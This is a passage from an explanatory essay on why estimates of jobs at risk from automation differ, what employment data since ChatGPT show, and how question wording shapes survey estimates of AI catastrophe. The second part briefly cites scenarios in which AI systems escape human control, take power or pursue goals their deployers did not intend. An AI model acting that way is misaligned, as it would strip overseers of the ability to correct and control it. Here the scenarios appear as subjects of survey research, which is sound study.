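Lorenz and colleagues came to think the choice of model mattered less than they had first argued. Their 2021 preprint, which Stephany and Lorenz wrote without Kluge, was subtitled *How Model Selection Determines Automation Forecasts*. They argued that the choice of model was the main reason earlier studies differed, and that variation in tasks within occupations mattered much less. The published 2023 version adds a test of the fractional model with one set of tasks per occupation, which gave 20% instead of 12%. In it they wrote that variation within occupations also plays a role, and they changed "determines" in the subtitle to "affects".

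They also reversed their view of which model fitted better. In the preprint they favoured the logit, apparently because it had a lower (better) Akaike information criterion, 347 against 1,122 for the fractional model. But this criterion can only compare models fitted to the same data, and the logit used 541 workers while the fractional model used 995. In 2023 they tested predictions for workers who had not been used to fit the models. The correlation between predictions and labels was 0.68 for the fractional model and slightly above 0.6 for the logit, and they concluded that the lower shares were more plausible. This test is fairer but still inexact, because each model was tested on its own version of the labels.

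### The other 38%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage replied to this kind of doubt in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (*Economics Letters*, 2017). They reported that the automation risk of US jobs drops from 38% to 9%, all else being equal, when the estimate accounts for the range of tasks within each occupation.

This 38% is unrelated to PwC's. Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2018), in *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, explain that it comes from applying Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach, so it ignores differences between workers in the same occupation, whereas PwC's 38% includes them. The two teams account for the gap between 47% and 9% differently. Arntz and colleagues attribute 29 points of it, from 38% to 9%, to variation within occupations. PwC's analysts attribute the 9 points between 47% and 38% partly to that variation, and the other 29 points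 to Arntz and colleagues' method.

"All else being equal" is a stronger claim than the 2016 paper could make, because that paper changed the data and the model as well as the unit. But the claim holds only for the models that Arntz and colleagues used. If a model pulls its predictions for uncertain cases towards the middle, moving from occupations to individual workers can lower the share of workers with an estimated risk above 70% even when their jobs are no safer. The same change of unit lowered Lorenz and colleagues' estimate by only two-fifths, compared with three-quarters for Arntz and colleagues.

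Coelli and Borland thought the 9% was low because 39 broad occupational groups and a fixed list of survey questions were too crude to capture the differences between occupations, or between routine work and non-routine manual work. They doubted that it had much to do with workers in the same occupation doing different tasks. Nedelkoska and Quintini's result counts against part of this, since they used much more detailed occupation codes and their US figure was still 10%. But finer codes can't make up for survey questions that don't distinguish jobs machines can do from jobs they can't.

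Arntz and colleagues also cited a German survey to support their 12% estimate for Germany. In the survey, 13% of employees thought it likely or highly likely that machines would replace their job. This is weak support, because employees who answer such a question take into account what their employer can afford and is likely to do, while the 12% estimate covers only what machines could do. Arnold and colleagues report that only a third of the 13% were worried about their own job security.

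### What accounts for the gap

The studies make it possible to put rough sizes on most of the choices between 47% and 9%.

| What changed | Who compared | Share at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data and occupational codes, probably | Arntz and colleagues | 47% to 38% |
| Occupations to jobs | Arntz and colleagues | 38% to 9% |
| Occupations to jobs | Lorenz and colleagues | 20% to 12% |
| Clear cases only to nearly all occupations | Lorenz and colleagues | 45% to 24% |
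| Rounded labels to shares of experts | Lorenz and colleagues | 24% to 12% |
| Predictors and classifier | PwC | 38% to 9% |
| Threshold from 50% to 90% | Coelli and Borland | 64% to 31% |

The rows can't be added up, because the effect of each choice depends on the others. The choice of unit matters more when a model produces many scores close to the threshold, and the choice of threshold matters less when most scores are near 0 or 1. Lorenz and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the unit from that of the model, but their table has no binary model for occupations, the combination Frey and Osborne used.

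All the teams behind the American figures relied on Frey and Osborne's labels and used a 70% threshold, so the labels explain none of the gap between those figures and the threshold doesn't cause it by itself. But the threshold greatly enlarges the effect of how the scores are distributed. In the opening example, the two teams have the same average risk, and with a threshold of 50% they would report almost the same number of high-risk jobs, 47 and 50.

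Most of the remaining gap seems to come from how sharply each model separated automatable jobs from the rest. The choice between a binary and a fractional model doesn't fully explain it, although binary models are commonly said to give high shares and fractional ones low shares. Nedelkoska and Quintini also trained their model on Frey and Osborne's yes-or-no labels, and their median job still scored 48%. They used a short list of survey questions chosen to match the engineering bottlenecks, and these evidently didn't separate the two kinds of job well. Lorenz and colleagues used 40 tasks and many personal characteristics, and their logit gave scores near 0 and 1. PwC tried three sets of predictors, and a larger set also pushed the scores further apart.

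Changing the unit probably accounts for a smaller part of the gap. It lowered the estimate by 8 points with Lorenz and colleagues' fractional model. Arntz and colleagues attribute 29 points to it, but their procedure also blurs the differences between occupations. Still, 8 points is large relative to a result of 12%, and nobody has shown that the effect would be equally small with American data.

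The teams disagree most about whether the middling scores are real. Coelli and Borland called Frey and Osborne's two clusters an artefact, and PwC's analysts said the same of Arntz and colleagues' low share of high-risk jobs. Osborne and Frey think their model's confidence is justified because it predicted hidden labels, while Lorenz and colleagues think the less confident model predicts better. None of these teams had labels for individual jobs. Frey and Osborne's panel and the Austrian experts judged occupations, and the models applied those judgements to workers. Experts would have to look at a bookkeeper's actual work to find out whether a score of 50% means that machines could do half the job or that the model couldn't classify it.

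## What employment data say about the estimates

We now have more than ten years of employment figures since Frey and Osborne published their scores, but the figures are hard to use as evidence of what machines can do. Firms don't automate everything that machines could do, and they can also cut jobs that no machine could do, because the work has moved abroad or customers have gone elsewhere.

The studies' deadlines were loose too. On the shortest reading, Frey and Osborne's horizon ended in 2023, but the OECD's doesn't end until the mid to late 2030s. US employment has grown since 2013, so anyone who read the 47% as a forecast of jobs lost within ten years was wrong. But Frey and Osborne had said they weren't forecasting that, so growth alone doesn't refute them.

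### Level and ranking

The share of jobs that machines could do might be 47%, 9% or something else. Employment figures can't show which, so researchers would have to check job by job whether machines could do the work.

We can use employment data to test the ranking of occupations by automation risk. If technology has a noticeable effect on employment, and the scores put occupations in roughly the right order, high-scoring occupations should grow more slowly than low-scoring ones. Frey and Osborne had tried to isolate the effect of technology, but employment also depends on other things, so Coelli and Borland asked only whether the scores helped to explain which occupations grew.

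Passing the test wouldn't be evidence for 47% over 9%, because two models can rank occupations identically and put very different shares of jobs above the threshold for high risk. The test also needs many scored occupations, so it can't be used on a forecast of a single catastrophe.

### US occupations from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in employment in 701 US occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and about 10.9% in the rest. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The data are compatible with growth in the high-risk occupations being anywhere from 8 percentage points slower to 1 point faster.

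The full scores predicted employment growth better than the high-risk category did. An increase in score from 0 to 1 was associated with growth 6.6 points lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Coelli and Borland then added the standard division of occupations into routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive work. They also tried an index of how routine an occupation's tasks are, available for 666 occupations.

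| Used to explain growth | Effect of Frey and Osborne's score going from 0 to 1 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | −6.6 points | 2.4% |
| Score and four types of work | −2.7 points | 8.4% |
| Four types of work alone | | 8.2% |
| Score and routine index | −1.6 points | 5.4% |
| Routine index alone | | 5.3% |

Frey and Osborne's scores added almost nothing to the model once it included the types of work. Routine cognitive jobs, which are mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, while the other three types grew by 11% to 12%. Frey and Osborne had rated 81% of employment in routine cognitive work as high-risk, so their scores mostly identified jobs that economists already expected to grow slowly. Starting the comparison in 2010 gave similar results.

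This counts against Frey and Osborne's claim that the older frameworks were inadequate for newer technology. But their most distinctive predictions concerned machines that firms had hardly begun to use by 2018, such as self-driving vehicles. Between 2013 and 2018 firms were still rolling out older office software, which the routine category describes best, so the test was fairer to the older framework than to theirs.

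One occupation, personal care aides, accounts for almost a fifth of the job growth in the high-risk group. These aides help elderly and disabled people with everyday activities. Frey and Osborne rated the occupation high-risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. The high-risk group had about 65 million workers in Frey and Osborne's data, so its 7.4% growth amounts to nearly 5 million jobs. Without the aides, the group would have grown by about 6%.

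The automation score for home care was probably wrong, although rising demand for care could in principle hide automation. Washing and dressing someone at home involves awkward physical work and caring for others, both of which Frey and Osborne had called obstacles to automation.

Coelli and Borland tested the physical obstacle to automation separately, because the high-risk occupations required more dexterity than the low-risk ones. They sorted occupations into thirds by how much perception and manipulation the work required. Employment in the lowest third grew about 6 points less than in the middle third, as the bottleneck theory implies. But employment in the top third grew no faster than in the middle, and Coelli and Borland called the evidence inconclusive.

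### The OECD's follow-up

The OECD similarly checked Nedelkoska and Quintini's scores in its 2021 brief, and they predicted employment better. It followed employment in 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012, the year of the survey behind the scores, to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of the occupations and 18% in the other half. The OECD concluded that its estimates had been good predictors of employment growth.

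The scores predicted which occupations would grow faster than others, but they didn't predict the 14%. The OECD also didn't test whether the scores predicted growth better than the routine categories alone, so its result could have the same explanation as Coelli and Borland's. And it weighted every occupation equally, regardless of size. Average growth across occupations was 12%, but total employment grew by only 8.4%.

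A few occupations shrank, including handicraft and printing workers, metal and machinery workers, and a residual group of clerical workers, whose numbers fell by 13.5%. The ranking was also badly wrong about food preparation assistants, who had the largest share of jobs at high risk, 50%, but whose employment grew faster than that of any other occupation except information technology professionals.

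The OECD found that countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 didn't have slower employment growth afterwards, and that they tended to have faster productivity growth. It suggested that automation had made goods and services cheaper and so raised demand for them. That may be right, but the national risk estimates are also unreliable. The two OECD papers' figures for the Slovak Republic differ threefold, and errors of that size would hide a real relationship between risk and employment growth.

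Changes in the workforce can hide the effects of automation too. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. The less educated group's employment rate still kept pace with everyone else's, largely because the group's share of the working-age population fell by about 4 percentage points between 2012 and 2019.

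### A forecast of employment in 2030

Osborne also worked on *The Future of Skills* (Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues, 2017), which tried to forecast employment directly. It asked panels of experts in Boston and London whether occupations would grow, stay the same or shrink by 2030, and how confident they were in their answers. The experts had to consider ageing, globalisation, urbanisation, inequality, politics and the environment as well as technology.

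Like Frey and Osborne, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on experts' labels and O*NET ratings. They chose the first ten occupations to label at random, and an algorithm then picked two more sets of ten from the kinds of occupation it was least certain about, whereas Frey and Osborne labelled only occupations they felt sure about. Bakhshi and colleagues also used 120 O*NET ratings instead of nine. With so many ratings, any two occupations look less alike, so a label for one gives less information about the other.

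About a fifth of workers, well below 47%, were in occupations likely to shrink as a share of the workforce. About a tenth were in occupations likely to grow, and the model gave no clear forecast for the remaining seven in ten. Oxford Martin School's *New study forecasts only one in five workers in declining occupations* (2017) gives only the first of these figures in its title.

The 20% doesn't contradict the 47%, which concerned only whether jobs could feasibly be automated. The 20% also doesn't mean that a fifth of workers will lose their jobs, because an occupation's share of the workforce can fall while its employment rises, and the experts expected the workforce as a whole to grow.

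Unlike the 47%, this forecast has a date and concerns something that statistical agencies count, so economists will be able to check it in 2030. One early sign in its favour is that Bakhshi and colleagues expected food preparation and hospitality to grow despite their low skill requirements, and food preparation was the OECD's most striking exception.

### Which bottlenecks held

After ChatGPT's release, Frey and Osborne returned to their three bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*, due to appear in the *Brown Journal of World Affairs* in January 2024. Frey (2023) summarised the paper for the Oxford Internet Institute in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*. He and Osborne argued that all three bottlenecks would continue to limit automation unless there were major breakthroughs, but they described each more narrowly than in 2013.

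Frey and Osborne's view of social intelligence as a barrier to automation changed the most. Their evidence in 2013 was that chat programs couldn't pass as human. Ten years later, Frey wrote that AI might replace people "in many virtual settings" and that a task someone can do remotely is potentially automatable. In-person meetings and long-standing relationships remained as barriers. The 2013 ratings for persuasion and negotiation don't separate work done face to face from work done by email, so a model built on them would now underestimate the automation risk of many office jobs.

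Frey and Osborne nearly reversed their argument about creativity. In 2013 they thought creative work was hard to automate because it was hard to specify what people value, but in their reappraisal the difficulty was novelty itself. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs", because nobody knows what to optimise for when the goal is something entirely new. That implies ordinary writing and illustration can be automated, and Frey and Osborne expected creative workers to face more competition and lower pay. They were judging GPT-4 and similar models, so the claim about breakthroughs applies to the AI of 2023.

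Perception and manipulation held up best as barriers to automation, partly because language models work mainly with text. Osborne said this was because people can't accept mistakes in the physical world. He expected AI to spread first in warehouses and customer service, where errors do less harm or engineers can simplify the surroundings. He gave driving as an example of work where the stakes were too high, although driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

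These changes have partly reversed the ranking of occupations. Frey and Osborne rated only 12% of employment among managers, professionals and technicians as high-risk. The newer exposure indices tend to give well-paid work higher scores, and *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations. Much clerical work scores high on both the old and new measures, so the biggest changes are in professional work.

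### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on the new ranking comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026 and divided occupations into fifths by exposure, using the labels GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

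From 2022 to 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

About half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it isn't a count of jobs lost to AI. Some of that growth may also come from people who would otherwise have worked in the more exposed occupations. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a less exposed job lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other.

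Several findings point to AI as a cause. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer occupations. They think AI may replace new graduates' textbook knowledge more easily than older colleagues' experience. ADP Research has also reported that in the year to July 2026, employment in the next age group, workers aged 26 to 30, fell by 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8% in the least exposed.

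Other findings are harder to explain if AI is the only cause. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for how much education each occupation requires, which could mean that demand for graduates fell for other reasons, or that AI replaces what graduates learned. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which contains few small firms and no new ones, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not estimate the effect of AI.

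National survey data, by contrast, showed no significant rise in unemployment among recent college graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that their unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

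Both results could be right, since young people who are shut out of exposed occupations may find other work instead of becoming unemployed. The survey is also much smaller than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. This fits Frey's rule about remote tasks, but it could also be because firms moved remote jobs abroad.

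Other American studies also disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites one, using data up to 2024, in which employment grew more in sectors more exposed to AI. In another, hiring of young workers in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, though part of the decline may have started earlier. The timing is a reason for caution about attributing the fall to AI, because few firms could have reorganised their work around the technology within months.

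### The Burning Glass report

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main estimate, reported by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, was that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

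The report attributed the shortfall to a lack of hiring, not layoffs, which matches the payroll data. But the 1.5 million is the gap between white-collar employment and its trend line, so it includes the effects of anything else that has slowed growth since 2019. The researchers named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other causes. If normal growth in white-collar jobs had been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower after 2019, there would be no shortfall.

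The estimated shortfall also depends on the starting year. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, Burning Glass's own chief economist, used the trend from 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew by 1.9% a year, and estimated a shortfall of roughly 3 million jobs. Part of the difference from the November report may come from which jobs he counted. His shortfall is 8% of the trend, which implies a trend level of about 37 million jobs, compared with 33.4 million in the November report.

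The report's figures on job adverts are closer to a test of AI's effect, because they compare industries. In industries where AI is widely used, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. But that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. If the industries that now use the most AI hired unusually many beginners during the boom, their entry-level share would have fallen even without AI.

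### Evidence from Europe

France and Germany show a similar pattern among young workers. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, introduced an indicator showing that employment of people starting their careers is falling in highly exposed occupations while total employment is stable. Banque de France's *Generative AI* found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. These findings make a purely American explanation less likely, but higher interest rates remain a possible cause because they rose in Europe too.

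The Banque de France also found that firms reporting intensive AI use didn't differ significantly from others in total employment, and that fewer contracts were ending, which offset some of the lost hiring. Comparing firms by AI use is more direct than comparing occupations by an exposure score. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, so if those that were already growing adopted it first, their growth could hide jobs that AI had replaced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that measures of adoption are poor.

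## How the question changes the answer about AI catastrophe

Frey and Osborne's labellers all answered the same question. People who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe often answer different ones, so people with the same beliefs can give different figures.

### Four things the question has to fix

Two people's estimates are comparable only if the question settles four points for both of them:

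- The event. Besides extinction and existential catastrophe, some forecasters ask about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, from which the rest could recover.
- The date. A question can ask about 2050, 2100 or all of the future.
- The causal role of AI. AI systems might escape human control, or people might use AI to design a virus or fight a war.
- Any condition. Some questions tell people to assume that very advanced AI will exist.

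To see how much these choices matter, imagine a researcher called Maria who has settled views about this century. She thinks that at most one of the following will happen by 2100:

| Outcome | Because AI systems escape control | Because people use AI to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1% | 1% |
| People survive but permanently lose control of their future | 3% | 1% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies and the rest recover | 2% | 4% |

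She also thinks that a third of the risk in the first two rows comes before 2050, and that another 4 percentage points come after 2100. She puts the chance that machines will be able to do every human task by 2100 at 60%, and thinks the outcomes in the first two rows can't happen without such machines. Her honest answers are then:

| Question | Maria's answer |
|---|---|
| Will everyone die by 2100 because AI systems escape control? | 1% |
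| Will everyone die by 2100 because of AI? | 2% |
| Will AI cause extinction or permanent loss of control by 2050? | 2% |
| The same, by 2100 | 6% |
| The same, at any time | 10% |
| The same, by 2100, if machines can do every task by then | 10% |
| Will at least a tenth of humanity die by 2100 because of AI? | 8% |
| Will AI cause any of the outcomes in the first table by 2100? | 12% |

Maria's highest answer is twelve times her lowest, though she never changes her mind. The gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI researchers' 5% is only slightly larger, at thirteen times. Two people who both answer 10% may also disagree, if one means the risk over all time and the other means the risk assuming advanced machines exist.

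People often blur these distinctions in public discussion. The title of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, is about extinction, but Paul Christiano, one of the people it refers to, wrote of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In Maria's table, most of the loss-of-control risk is in the row where people survive.

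Time frames can also change when estimates are repeated, as happened with Frey and Osborne's "decade or two". In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) quoted this correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over a decade would mean a risk of only about 4% by the end of 2030.

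At the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) defines "X-risk" as extinction caused by AI, though the term usually means existential risk. He calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation depends on the narrow definition, because it wouldn't work for a catastrophe that people survived.

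Specialists' estimates depend heavily on the role AI must play for a catastrophe to count. In an August 2020 survey, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how likely various scenarios were, assuming AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which AI systems took power or pursued the wrong goals. Wars made worse by AI, deliberate misuse and unlisted scenarios made up the rest. For that respondent, a question only about AI systems escaping control would leave out half the risk.

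### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The most recent full results are from the October 2023 survey, published in a journal as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For that survey, AI Impacts invited everyone it could contact who had published in the previous year at any of six leading conferences and journals. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences.

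According to AI Impacts, 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Respondents received $50, and the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk.

Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

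| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

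The second question got the highest answers, although it describes the narrower event. Any extinction that happens because people can't control advanced AI is also an extinction caused by AI advances, so the narrower event can't be more likely. People often make this mistake when a question names a specific cause, because the cause makes the event easier to imagine.

The answers to the two questions differ less than their medians do, however. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%, depending on whether more than half of the respondents gave at least 10%. The share who did was 47% for one question and 51% for the other, and that four-point difference was enough to double the median. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, though the 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for these two questions.

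The last column is a threshold statistic, like the share of jobs at high risk. It counts people whose answers were at least 10%, just as Frey and Osborne counted workers whose occupations reached 70%, and it is just as easy to mistake for a probability. On the question about long-run effects, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, but 58% gave them at least 5%. The share who gave at least 10% had been 48% in 2022, a year earlier, although the median was 5% in both years.

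Even the exact wording of the threshold matters when answers are round numbers. Grace and colleagues describe the 41% to 51% as respondents who gave a "greater than 10% chance" in one passage and at least 10% in another. Only "at least 10%" can be right, because if 51% of respondents had given more than 10% to the second question, its median would have been above 10%.

The means differ much more than the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first question, pulled up by a minority who gave very high probabilities. The mean for an extremely bad long-run effect was only 9%. If the two questions concern roughly the same event, the second mean should be the higher one, because anyone who doubts that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist should give a higher answer when told to assume it. The answer format may explain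 the reversal. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must also think about the good and neutral ones, and some may have counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad".

AI Impacts deliberately asked about more than extinction because it was interested in any outcome that would in effect end humanity. As a result, it acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and the group warns that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

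The answers are also three years old. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion has probably shifted, but the questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

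### Every task and every occupation

The same survey contains a close parallel to the dispute about 9% and 47%. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

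| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the automation studies, the choice between tasks and occupations changed the estimates because most occupations include some tasks that are hard to automate. Once machines can do every task, no such tasks remain. If combining tasks into a job is itself difficult, it counts as one more task. The date when machines can do every occupation should therefore be no later than the date when they can do every task, or only slightly later.

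Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap is so large. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about machines in general.

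*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the gap to framing. But it describes the question about tasks as one about machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is close to what Walsh asked his respondents, and much easier to achieve than doing every task. If the survey had used that wording, part of the gap would have been reasonable.

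The answers also depended on whether respondents estimated years or probabilities. Half of them estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half estimated the chance within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. The second method also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

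The published date of 2047 combines both groups. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement, so the date depends partly on the analysts' choices. Grace and colleagues also estimated the date by asking respondents how much of the progress to human level in their own field had happened during their career. If progress continued at the same speed, the median field would reach human level in 19 years.

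These differences affect estimates of catastrophe, because a researcher who expects the most dangerous machines around 2047 should give a higher probability of catastrophe by 2100 than one who expects them in 2116. The survey's respondents could apparently hold either view depending on the question. Grace and colleagues didn't ask anyone for the year by which the chance of extinction would reach 10%. If respondents behaved as they did with the other dates, their answers to that question would imply a nearer risk than their answers to a question about the probability within a fixed period.

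### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of wording comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, published with the results of its 2022 tournament in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. Other respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

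The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it doesn't show which mattered more. People who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, a large probability for human extinction. The examples could lead people to place extinction among the rare events on the list. Someone without a settled opinion may take the rough size of their answer from the scale.

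The lower median isn't necessarily better. It implies that human extinction this century is fifty times less likely than the example of death by lightning, and few respondents can have had evidence for that. The result is a reason to distrust both medians as measures of public belief. The question also covered extinction from any cause, not only AI.

AI Impacts thinks the problem is unlikely to affect its own survey much. It gives several reasons:

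- A person who really means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny probabilities.
- Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher answers than the rest. If careful thought led people to much smaller numbers, theirs should have been lower.
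- It knows of only one experiment that has found the effect.

The first reason is a good reply to the idea that people round tiny numbers up. It is a weaker reply to the idea that people take their number from the scale, because someone with no clear opinion could easily choose 5% to mean "unlikely, but possible". The third reason is better evidence, though people who have thought a lot about the subject have probably also read other people's percentages. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the public, so a "1 in X" scale would probably move their answers less. But with a ratio of 750,000, even a much smaller effect could matter.

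Errors in only the smallest answers would make little difference. If everyone who answered 1% had answered one in a million instead, the median would still be 5%, and the mean of 16.2% would hardly fall, because most of it comes from people who gave high probabilities.

Offering ranges instead of a blank space may also affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' first question with an audience at Harvard University. People chose from a set of ranges. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Besides the ranges, the paper lists several other possible reasons for the difference from the AI researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the altered question added a condition that AI development would be "unimpeded", and AI had improved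 a great deal since 2023. The data can't separate these explanations.

### Two questions for the same specialists

In the surveys described so far, different people answered each wording. In May 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk each answered two versions of a question, one after the other, so any difference between their answers came from the wording. About 117 people had been invited, from organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

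Both versions asked for the probability that the future would have "drastically less" value than was possible. In the first, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical research on AI safety, and in the second it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

| Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |

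The medians differed by only ten percentage points, but some individuals' answers differed much more. One respondent gave 20% to the first version and 90% to the second, because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 10% and 50%. The 50% included futures that were disappointing only because nobody had built sufficiently advanced AI, and the respondent added that on a narrower reading of the second version the answer would be more like 15%.

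The event was also unclear. One respondent, who gave 20% to both, noted that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might be terrible, or might be far better than the present but still fall short of what was possible. The respondent tried to split the difference between these readings. AI Impacts' questions exclude the second kind of future, because it would not count as extinction or disempowerment.

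These medians are four to six times the 5% in AI Impacts' survey, partly because the question covered a broader event and partly because the respondents had chosen to work on the problem. The organiser of their survey also warned that people's opinions might have affected whether they replied.

### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words instead of asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024, the team invited a random selection of 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted 3,718 of the written answers into categories, with up to three categories for each answer.

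| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

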